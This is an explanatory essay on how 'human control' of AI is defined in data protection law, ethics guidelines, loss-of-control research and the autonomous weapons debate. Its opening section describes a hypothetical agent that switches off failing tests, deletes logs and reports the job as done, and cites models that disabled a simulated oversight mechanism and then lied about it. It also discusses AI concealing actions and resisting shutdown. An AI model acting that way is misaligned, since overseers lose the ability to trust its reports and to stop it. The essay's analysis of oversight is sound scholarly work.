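# How "human control" moved from AI ethics guidelines into the debate on loss of control

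## What "human control" of AI can mean

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people to direct, constrain or stop an AI system before or while it acts. The phrase appears in ethics guidelines, in the debate on autonomous weapons, in the European Union's AI Act and in the safety policies of the companies that build the most capable models. In some of these texts it means that a competent person must be accountable for a machine's decision, and in others that people must still be able to stop a machine that acts against their wishes.

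Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a bank uses a model to score loan applicants by comparing them with past borrowers. One applicant scores below the cut-off, but a loan officer may overrule the score. He reads the file, sees that an illness explains the missed payments, and grants the loan. His power to do so rests on the legal idea that people have a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines repeat this idea under the heading *Human Agency and Oversight*.

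Now take an engineer at a software firm who gives a job to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps with tools such as a code editor. She asks it to make a program pass its tests. The agent switches off the tests that fail, deletes the log entries that record the change, and reports the job as done. When she notices, the agent is still running with access to the firm's servers, and she has to stop it. Researchers have produced simpler versions of this in the laboratory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that draws on more than 100 experts, describe models that received a goal with the instruction to reach it "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. (To say that an agent "hides" something is a claim about its outputs and their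 effect on people. It leaves open whether the system has experiences of any kind.)

People use "human control" for both the officer and the engineer stepping in to change what a machine has done, but the threat to that control comes from different sources. The scoring model may be wrong or unfair, but it doesn't keep the officer from seeing the file or block his decision. If he can't exercise his power in practice, the cause is the bank, which may have trained him badly or given him only two minutes per applicant. The engineer may have all the powers she needs from her employer and still fail, because the agent's own conduct affects what she knows and perhaps also whether her order to stop works.

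The officer's case illustrates the governance meaning of control. People and institutions have a duty to ensure that someone competent and answerable decides, reviews or can intervene. The engineer's case illustrates the loss-of-control meaning, in which control can fail because a capable system acts beyond or against human direction.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists four things reviewers need: usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to change what happens, and the practical ability to do so. Without these, their approval is largely a formality. At the bank, management can provide all four. The engineer may have the time and the authority, but the agent itself wrote or deleted some of the records she relies on, and changing her job description would not fix that.

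### Oversight, and the person in the "loop"

Human oversight is a broader and looser term than human control. It means watching, reviewing and answering for what a system does, with or without the power to intervene immediately. An auditor who reviews last year's loan decisions exercises oversight, though she can no longer control them.

Many definitions, however, include the power to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its use creates risks. The paper divides this work into layers. At the bank, the officer who corrects a single score would do real-time oversight, a developer who sees the scores drift over several months and retrains the model would do systemic oversight, and a compliance officer who enforces the bank's legal duties would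 do compliance oversight. According to the paper, people can intervene only if they understand when to act and have enough causal influence to do so. An organisation that gives someone the responsibility without that influence creates an illusion of control.

The best-known terms for a person's role in controlling AI, such as "human in the loop", come from military engineering. A control loop measures what a machine is doing, compares this with what it should be doing, and corrects the difference. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) report that the earliest distinct use of "human in the loop" they found in print was in a 1958 report by the US Naval Research Laboratory, but the idea already appeared in a 1954 article by the engineers Birmingham and Taylor. Engineers at the time wanted missile-aiming systems to be precise, and human operators made this difficult because people adapt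 to the task in front of them. Their adaptation can help compensate for a badly designed machine, but it also means that no fixed equation can predict what they will do. Birmingham and Taylor therefore wanted the operator's task to be, wherever practicable, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". They treated monitoring the machine for safety as a separate job.

The phrase "in the loop" originally described a person as a component of a system, but its use later became inconsistent. In 1963 Joseph Shea, the manager of the Apollo programme, listed "man out of the loop" among the catch phrases of the field. By the early 1990s "human in the loop" could refer to a person who trains an algorithm, and some authors used it for any human involvement.

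The term "human on the loop" came later. The earliest use Anderson and Fort found is from 2000, in work on touch-based devices, where it had nothing to do with supervision. Its use for a person who monitors an automated process goes back to at least 2009, two years before the 2011 date they give. In a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, which the trade magazine Computerwoche quoted, the US Air Force expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions.

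"Human in command" has a political origin. Anderson and Fort credit the term to the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines, while noting a few online uses from 2017. The opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) deserves more weight than they give it. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions, adopted it on 31 May 2017 and called for a "human-in-command approach" when presenting it. The EESC quoted the opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, who explained that people should have technical control and also decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which jobs and which medical decisions to hand over.

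In current usage, a person in the loop approves each decision, as the loan officer does if he has to sign off on every application. A person on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, as the engineer does. A person in command decides whether and how to use the system, as the bank's directors did when they chose to buy a scoring model.

The European Commission lists all three as ways to achieve oversight under the 2019 guidelines, but the expert group defines them slightly differently from plain usage. "In the loop" means that people can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. "On the loop" means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it once it runs. "In command" means that people oversee the system's economic, social, legal and ethical effects and decide when to use it.

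Anderson and Fort object that these definitions place the human outside the machine and drop the older sense of the human as a part of it. The objection has some force at the bank, where an officer who only clicks "approve" all day is called an overseer but functions as a component. The older and newer definitions also share a gap that matters more for the engineer, because neither includes a machine that works around the person. The engineers of the 1950s worried about an unpredictable person in an otherwise predictable system, while the EU group wanted people to guard against a system's harmful effects.

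### How control fails

The most familiar failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer who has seen the score come out right for months and has a queue of files waiting will start to agree with it by habit, even though he still has the power to overrule it.

Misalignment is a different problem, in which a system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. It need not involve malice or even much ability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same spot during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned an aim that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. Misalignment can also arise when the stated goal is a poor substitute for the real one,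 as with the engineer's request to make a program "pass its tests".

This broad definition of misalignment includes many ordinary malfunctions, such as the coin collector's, that don't threaten human control. The same fault is more worrying in a system that can plan, use tools and get round the people who supervise it, so the debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The bank's scoring model, which does one narrow job, is not one of them.

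Writers on loss of control usually distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, the system undermines control, for instance by concealing its actions or resisting shutdown. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the passive form as people ceasing to exercise meaningful oversight, for a variety of reasons. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as people delegating important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or that leave people little incentive to attempt it.

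The passive form complicates the contrast between the bank and the software firm. One officer who accepts scores without checking them shows automation bias. If most lenders, employers and public offices come to work that way, and nobody can still decide otherwise, the result is passive loss of control, even though no machine has resisted anyone. The two meanings of control are closest here. Yet the passive form has received less attention. According to the 2025 edition, researchers had studied active and unintentional scenarios the most, and the 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control covers only the active form, mentioning the passive one in a footnote.

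Usage also varies on how bad things must get before the term applies. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. By that standard, the engineer who shuts down her agent the same afternoon has not lost control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also uses a lower threshold, under which developers lose control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This could happen long before anyone tries to shut the system down.

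*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found none good enough to act on. It also searched defence, aviation and nuclear safety without finding a usable one. Even the two texts produced through the widest consultation, the International AI Safety Report and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, differed significantly. One response has been to grade the outcome by how severe it is and how hard it is to end. "Deviation" is mild and brief, "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is both severe and lasting. These grades at least separate minor incidents, such as a deleted log file, from the end of human self-government.

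### Five questions for any text

Because the meaning of "human control" varies so much, it helps to ask the same questions about every guideline, law, treaty proposal or company policy that mentions it.

1. *Who is the human?* It may be a user, an operator, a developer, a state or humanity as a whole. One of these can keep control while another loses it, which is why Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat control as always relative to who has it and at what level.
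2. *What does that human control?* The object may be a single decision, a weapon, a product on the market or a model.
3. *When?* People can exercise control during design, during use or, in a weaker sense, afterwards, although Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would call most of what happens afterwards oversight.
4. *What does the text assume about the system?* A rule for a tool that makes mistakes may not suit a system that can conceal them.
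5. *What counts as failure?* A text may fear that nobody reviewed a decision, that nobody can answer for it, or that nobody can stop the machine.

| Question | Bank officer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the human? | A user of the model, answerable to the bank | The operator of the agent, who depends on the model's developer |
| What does that person control? | One decision on one loan | The conduct of a running agent |
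| When? | Before the decision takes effect | While the agent acts, within limits set in advance |
| What is the assumption about the system? | It can be wrong or unfair, but does not interfere with review | It can act on its own and conceal what it does |
| What counts as failure? | No competent person really reviewed the score, or no one answers for it | The agent carries on against her instructions, or she cannot find out what it did |

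In practice, both columns can apply to the same system. For example, a bank can give its loan files to an agent built on a frontier model, and the officer who supervises that agent will need the protections in both columns.

### Two disputed questions

It is an open question whether "human control" moved from ethics guidelines into the debate on systems that escape human direction. Bengio and colleagues trace the worry about machines beyond human control to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who were writing decades before the guidelines. The two uses may have developed separately and later appeared in the same policy documents. Shared wording is not enough to show a connection, since "in the loop" alone has referred to a missile operator, a trainer of algorithms and a reviewer of decisions. Better evidence would be a writer on one side who demonstrably took a definition, a rule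 or an argument from the other.

The other dispute is a practical one about whether the governance meaning, which already has laws and institutions behind it, helps people who worry about capable, misaligned systems. It may help them, because a duty to give someone the time, authority and technical means to stop a machine is useful whatever the reason for stopping it. But it may also obscure the danger if lawmakers come to believe that a named reviewer is enough protection against a system that can mislead the reviewer.

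## Control as a person who answers for the decision: data protection law and ethics guidelines

Suppose the bank had refused the applicant whose illness explained the missed payments, and nobody there could tell her why. Many data protection lawyers and writers on AI ethics would say the bank had wronged her even if the score was accurate. They think an institution that lets a machine make decisions about people owes those people a person who can understand the decision, explain it, reverse it and answer for it.

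Some of the best reasons for this view come from Koulu (2020), a critic of how the EU has applied it. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* looks at automated decisions in courts and public offices, starting from discretion, the freedom of a judge or official to depart from the usual answer. Lawmakers write rules for typical cases, so someone has to notice when a case isn't typical, as the loan officer did when he read about the illness. People who seek justice also want someone to hear them out. Koulu cites research in social psychology that found that feeling heard depends on having the chance to speak one's mind, and not necessarily on written reasons. Judges give written reasons to show the losing side that the court considered its arguments.

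The argument from discretion was easier to make in 2020. A scoring model of that time might have had no way to account for an illness, whereas a current language model can read the whole file and may well take it into account. But the applicant's claim to a person who answers for the decision doesn't depend on how capable the machine is. She can complain about an officer, appeal against his decision or sue his employer, and the law has no comparable way to hold a model responsible.

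Human decision-makers can be arbitrary too, and many exercise very little discretion. Koulu concedes that courts and public agencies already handle most routine matters with standard solutions, so that in a sense the human is "already out of the loop". She thinks human decision-makers matter most in exceptional cases. This narrows the claim but creates a practical problem, because an institution that automates its routine cases still needs a way to find the exceptions.

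### From a French law to the GDPR

The legal rule dates from January 1978, when France passed a data protection act after a public outcry over a plan to link government files on citizens. The act barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the "sole basis" of a decision. The act also gave people the right to know and challenge the reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

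Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to all member states. It gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based "solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission described automation bias, without using the term, when it explained its 1992 draft of the directive. It warned that the output of sophisticated software has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility.

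Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, keeps the core of this right. It allows solely automated decisions in three situations: when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. Koulu thinks these exceptions are broad enough to take away much of the rule's force. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still offer safeguards, including at least the right "to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", to put one's own view and to contest the decision. (The "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The term has nothing to do with controlling a machine.)

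The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid it by paying an employee to click through the scores. Koulu reports that guidance on Article 22 from the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had argued that it only supplied scores and left the decisions to the banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So if a loan officer nearly always follows the score, the agency that calculated it may legally count as having made the decision.

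These rules apply to one person and one decision at a time. They entitle the applicant to have someone review the decision in her case, but they give neither her nor the officer any power to switch off the scoring model.

### From rights to general principles

The ethics guidelines of the late 2010s extended the idea beyond personal data. The EU's guidelines were written by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which published a draft in December 2018. The *Draft ethics guidelines* drew openly on the EU's own catalogue of fundamental rights and on AI4People, an academic project. AI4People had sorted existing AI principles, including the 2017 Asilomar principles, under four headings from medical ethics and added a fifth. One of the four was autonomy, which in medicine protects a patient's right to decide about treatment. The draft redefined it for AI as "freedom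 from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems".

The draft uses this idea to derive rights that protect people against companies and employers that use AI, although out of context it sounds like a precaution against rebellious machines. Consumers and users should know when they are dealing with an AI system, have a say in whether it makes decisions about them, and be able to opt out or withdraw. A footnote adds that workers should have a say in how AI systems operate in their workplace.

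The final version of the guidelines, published in April 2019, made "human agency and oversight" the first of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". The group defined three roles for a person, in, on or above the loop, and stated that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A checklist for practitioners covers who oversees the system, when and with what tools that person can intervene, and whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. From early on, therefore, the governance meaning of control included a means of stopping the machine, though only as one item on a list.

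In a White Paper of February 2020, the Commission matched the form of oversight to the stakes. In Koulu's summary of its examples, only a person could reject an application for social security benefits, but a machine could reject a credit card application if a person could review the refusal afterwards. For other systems, the Commission suggested monitoring with a stop button, or limits built in at the design stage, such as a driverless car that hands control to a human in certain situations.

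In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It isn't legally binding. The original text called for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination". In May 2024 the OECD changed this to "capacity for human agency and oversight". The EU's expert group had used "human agency and oversight" as a heading five years earlier.

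The 2024 revision also added a clause closer to the engineer's problem of controlling the system itself. If AI systems "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour", people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission them. The OECD put this clause under robustness, security and safety but kept human agency and oversight under human rights and democratic values, so the standard covers human responsibility and the ability to shut a system down under different principles.

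The OECD's published reasons don't show that it added the clause out of concern about systems that escape human direction. In a report to its governing council, the OECD (2024) explained the revision by pointing to the rise of models that can serve many purposes and generate new content. *Evolving with innovation* (2024), an OECD blog post that gives only its writers' views, says that the principles address "tangible AI risks" such as misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The clause still covers undesired behaviour from any cause, so it would apply to an agent that deletes its logs, but it doesn't cover the possibility that such an agent might interfere with the override.

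In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation. It requires that states can always attribute responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", and its definition of human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as supervision by individuals. People may cede control to an AI system in limited contexts, but that choice remains theirs, and the system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". As a rule, they should not cede decisions about life and death. This passage covers people giving control away, which is close to the passive form of loss of control, but not a system taking control from them.

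*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), a study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles from governments, companies, civil society and others. "Human control of technology" appeared in 69 percent of them, or about 25 documents. It was among the less common of the study's eight themes, since fairness appeared in all 36 documents, and privacy and accountability in 97 percent each. The study summarised the core of the theme as the principle that important decisions should remain subject to human review. The theme combined a right to such review, a right to opt out of automated decisions, and more general calls to keep AI under human control. The 69 percent therefore can't show how many of the documents were written with a system like the engineer's agent in mind.

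### Koulu on the EU's texts

In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) asked whether the EU's faith in human oversight was justified. She analysed the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018, the expert group's final guidelines, and a Commission communication of April 2019 that repeated the group's recommendations on oversight almost word for word. She used the policy scholar Carol Bacchi's method, "What's the Problem Represented to Be?", which assumes that a proposed solution reveals what its writers think is wrong. The analyst starts from the solution, in this case human control, and asks what problem it presupposes, what assumptions it rests on and what it leaves out.

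She then compared the results with decades of research on people who supervise machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed eleven statements about what humans and machines each do better. He rated humans better at judgment and improvisation, for example, and machines better at speed and computation. Later research found that this division can work badly. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" described how designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when something goes wrong. People tend to do both badly because monitoring is boring, frequent alarms dull their attention, and their skills fade without practice.

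Koulu found almost nothing of this in the EU's texts. They don't cover whether overseers can do what is expected of them, when they should intervene or what expertise they need. She reads them as a return to Fitts's division between humans and machines, with the humans in charge.

Her criticism is largely right about the main text of the guidelines but a little too strong for the document as a whole, because the group's checklist includes a question about whether organisations have taken safeguards against over-reliance on AI at work. The Commission had described the basic problem, that people defer to machines, in 1992. Since EU institutions knew this, it is harder to excuse how little they said about what an overseer would need to avoid deferring to the machine.

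Policymakers keep recommending human supervision even though it works poorly. Koulu thinks one reason is that it makes automated decisions seem legitimate, since people associate fairness with a human decision-maker. It is also convenient, because an organisation can install oversight without changing much else and prove from its records that someone completed the required step. In her second article, she warns that oversight could become an "empty procedural shell", which would justify more automation while protecting nobody.

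Koulu's most important claim for the history of "human control" is that a fear of losing control already underlay the ethical language. Her evidence is mostly grammatical. The EU's texts describe AI systems as acting, learning and manipulating, but hardly mention the developers who build them or the organisations that buy them. This makes the danger seem to come from the technology itself, with human oversight as the last line of defence. She sees this as an echo of "the deeply-rooted concern for the loss of control", and asks how far the texts reflect public debate about the existential dangers of "strong" general AI.

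If Koulu is right, an early form of the loss-of-control meaning was already present in the ethics debate and didn't have to come from outside. But the evidence is thin. Engineers and officials routinely make a machine the subject of a sentence, and someone who writes that a system "learns" isn't necessarily afraid of it. Koulu worked from the published texts and didn't interview the people who wrote them or study their deliberations. She may instead have identified a general unease about machines that is much older than either debate and shaped each separately.

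The AI HLEG draft listed lethal autonomous weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" among the critical concerns on which the group's members could not agree. That phrase was already a slogan in arms control, and the group evidently took it from there.

### The human who takes the blame

Oversight can also harm the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over the machine. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

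One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, and the operators thought the valve was shut. Another case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which happened after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly the aircraft by hand. In both cases people blamed human error, although the design of the system had contributed to the disaster. As Koulu explains, Elish traces part of this to aviation certification standards, which recognise only mechanical failure as the machine's fault. When pilot and automation share control and nothing has broken, only the pilot is left to blame.

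The loan officer is in a similar position. He signed every refusal, including any in which the bank's model turns out to have discriminated against the applicant.

Defenders of human oversight can find a partial answer in the legal texts. The GDPR places the duty to provide human intervention on the organisation, not on the individual employee. The OECD asks those who develop and operate AI to manage its risks according to "their roles, the context, and their ability to act", which, taken seriously, rules out blaming someone who could not have acted differently. Others want to change how systems are designed. The legal scholar Marco Almada, whom Koulu cites, proposes "contestability by design", meaning that developers should build in a way to challenge decisions from the start instead of relying on someone to catch errors afterwards. Despite her criticism, Bainbridge expected people to stay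 involved in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them.

These answers deal with legal responsibility better than with attention. A reviewer with full authority and a fair employer may still get bored when checking hundreds of files a week, and experiments on human supervisors are needed to show how much training and better design can help. The problem Elish describes is also worse in the engineer's case. The pilots and plant operators had misleading or incomplete information because of how people had designed the equipment. If the engineer signs off on work that her agent has misreported, she may take the blame for something the agent's own conduct kept her from seeing.

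### The five questions answered

1. *Who is the human?* It is usually an employee or official who reviews the decision, with the organisation legally answerable behind them. UNESCO adds the public. The person affected has rights against the organisation but doesn't control the system.
2. *What does that human control?* In data protection law it is a single decision about a single person. The ethics guidelines extend this to the use of a whole system, including the choice not to use it.
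3. *When?* Control comes mainly before a decision takes effect or when someone contests it. The EU group's stop button and the OECD's override clause add control while the system is running.
4. *What do the texts assume about the system?* They assume that it may be wrong, biased, opaque or manipulative towards its users, but that it leaves the records intact and stops when someone tells it to.
5. *What counts as failure?* Control fails if nobody with the authority and competence to change the decision really considered the case, or if nobody answers for it afterwards. A signature alone doesn't prevent this.

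## Control as human judgement over the use of force: the autonomous weapons debate

Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. A bank can later grant a loan it wrongly refused, but an air strike can't be undone, so human control over these weapons has to work before or during the attack. A later inquiry can establish who was to blame, but it can't be the main protection.

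The debate on autonomous weapons produced the standard of *meaningful human control*, which requires human involvement to be substantial and not a formality. The EU's expert group and many other writers on AI have borrowed the phrase from arms control.

### From a Pentagon rule to a shared phrase

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It required designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon could apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive did not ban any class of weapon or require a person to approve each target. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picked its own targets. The directive did not specify how much judgement was "appropriate".

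The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, coined "meaningful human control" in a 2013 commentary on British military doctrine. The UK's policy was that its weapons would "always be under human control", and adding "meaningful" raised the question of what that control amounted to. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives this history. It also cites a 2010 statement in which a group of experts in Berlin warned of "the loss of human control" over security, lethal force and the conduct of war. The wording resembles today's warnings about AI, but the passage doesn't mention machines that resist their operators.

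Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Many welcomed "meaningful human control" as a basis for discussion, and even a government that rejected a ban could accept the phrase. A ban has to specify which machines it covers, and there was no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Requiring human control avoided that problem and did not depend on predictions about technology. It also fit the law of war, which places its duties on people. The US and the UK already had policies that required human judgement or human control in some form.

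The phrase "meaningful human control" could also be read in opposite ways. Many campaigners held that a weapon that picks its own targets is by definition outside such control, so accepting the standard meant accepting a ban. A defence ministry could answer that careful design and testing provide enough control without anyone approving each target. UNIDIR noted both readings and suggested that states might not need a precise definition, since the law of war also uses terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them.

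### What Article 36 wanted people to control

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for the Geneva delegates that Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control.

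Suppose an army has a drone that circles over an area and attacks any radar with a certain signal. (Israel's Harpy works in roughly this way.) The paper names four elements that strengthen human control, and each of them applies to the drone:

- *Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.* The drone behaves as expected within known limits, fails safely if something breaks, and allows its operators to find out why it chose a target.
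- *Accurate information for the user.* The commander knows what she wants to achieve, how the drone works and what else is in the area.
- *Timely human action.* She launches the drone while her information is still current, and there is a way to intervene in time.
- *Accountability.* Identifiable people will face consequences for what they did or failed to do, and so will the organisations behind them.

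Even an automatic cut-off could satisfy the third element. A person must start the process, but the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days.

Roff and Moyes are stricter about what people must control. They require human control over each individual attack, using "attack" in its legal sense. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. Roff and Moyes infer that someone must make a legal judgement about every attack separately, so a general's approval of a month-long operation is not enough. The drone also needs a new human order before it moves from one attack to the next.

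However, the law doesn't specify how long an attack may last or how much ground it may cover. An army could send the drone over a whole province for two days and call everything it hits one attack. Roff and Moyes want the standard of meaningful human control to prevent this, but that would require states to agree on limits of time and area.

Roff also insists that control in this sense consists of systems, processes and doctrines that operate before, during and after a weapon's use, rather than physical command of the weapon. A commander can therefore have control over a drone that nobody is steering. The engineers who set the drone's limits contribute to that control, as do the officers who train its crews, the commander who decides where to send it and the court that may later judge her.

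The Future of Life Institute, an organisation known for warnings about extreme risks from advanced AI, funded the briefing paper. Roff and Moyes write that when a user's goal changes, the system must be "aligned with that new goal", but they mean a weapon that follows updated orders, and their safeguards are for machines that break or behave unpredictably. The grant shows that people working on autonomous weapons and people worried about far more capable AI were in touch by 2016, but not that either group had adopted the other's idea of control.

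### Different weapons, different levels of control

A single rule for every weapon is hard to apply to existing ones. UNIDIR cites the military analyst Paul Scharre, who pointed out that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in Geneva in 2014. A ship's missile defences, for example, may have to fire before any person could approve the shot.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini responded with a graded model in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They build on five levels of control that the roboticist Noel Sharkey had described:

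1. A person considers and selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the stricter levels by default, because nobody can be sure how such weapons will behave in battle. States could allow less control only for exceptions that they list in an international agreement, and defences against incoming missiles are an obvious candidate. Even then, a person must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, and a court must be able to hold that person responsible. Decisions about life and death must also remain with moral agents, which excludes machines.

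This solves the missile defence problem without giving up the standard. Its main practical weakness is that it depends on agreement between states that want very different exceptions. The levels also describe only a person's formal role, so at level 3 an officer who studies a target for an hour is classed the same as one who approves it at a glance.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what makes human control meaningful. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control their actions if those actions come from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to people and machines working together and proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human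 control.

The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Suppose the enemy moves a radar into the courtyard of a hospital. The commander who launched the drone wants to destroy air defences, but she also wants to spare patients. If the drone responds only to the radar signal, it will attack, and it fails the tracking condition even though she launched it freely. The army could give the drone a way to recognise hospitals and turn back, or use the simpler model only over the open sea, where there are no hospitals.

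The second condition is *tracing*. The outcome must be traceable to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition would fail if the drone's engineers knew it could not recognise hospitals but assumed that checking for them was the commander's job, while she believed the drone would do it. Only the commander would have accepted responsibility, and she would not have understood the danger. The army could still punish her, but she would then be in the position Elish describes, taking the blame for a system she was never able to understand.

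On this account, a soldier who approves targets he doesn't understand is in the loop but lacks meaningful control, while people can have such control over a system that acts alone. But much depends on whose reasons count as "relevant", since a commander, a civilian and a military lawyer may disagree about the same strike. Tracking is also hard to verify, because a drone that turns back from every hospital in tests may still fail to recognise one that looks different. And neither condition explicitly requires that anyone be able to stop the system, which is what the engineer with the runaway agent needs most.

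Because the conditions don't mention weapons, they are easy to apply elsewhere. The 2018 article also considered self-driving cars. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the account to analyse cars that switch between automatic and human driving. Such a car may return control to a driver who has only a few seconds to react and doesn't know which situations the software can't handle. It is doubtful that this driver meets the tracing condition, even though he is at the wheel. *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022), by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, derived four design properties for AI systems in general and used hiring software as one example. One property is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

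In this case the idea clearly passed from the debate on weapons to those on cars and hiring, since the later papers explicitly build on the earlier ones. It kept its governance meaning, however, and its use as a model for frontier AI is a separate proposal.

### Vague wording and twenty-second approvals

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces choose targets, criticised the phrase in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argued that diplomats were debating the meaning of words without looking at military practice. In a planned air strike, intelligence analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders share the decisions, and a pilot who drops a GPS-guided bomb on coordinates others have chosen may never see the target. It is hard to say how much more control that pilot has than the operator of an autonomous weapon. A standard applied only to the last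 person involved before the explosion would not cover most of the points at which armed forces exercise or lose control.

Roff and Moyes partly anticipated this by including design, training and accountability. They also defended the vagueness of "meaningful", which they described as a sign that governments still had to work out what kind of control was necessary. That was reasonable in 2016, when a stricter phrase might have ended the talks. But the vagueness also lets a government endorse the phrase for years without changing any of its weapons.

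In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. One officer recalled spending about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military disputed these accounts. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

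The officers were anonymous, and their accounts don't show how long reviews took in general. If the accounts are accurate, the approvals resembled pressing a button because a computer indicated a target, which Roff and Moyes refused to call control. Automation bias and pressure to approve many strikes quickly are likely causes. The case falls outside most proposed rules on autonomous weapons, because Lavender only recommended targets and people ordered the strikes.

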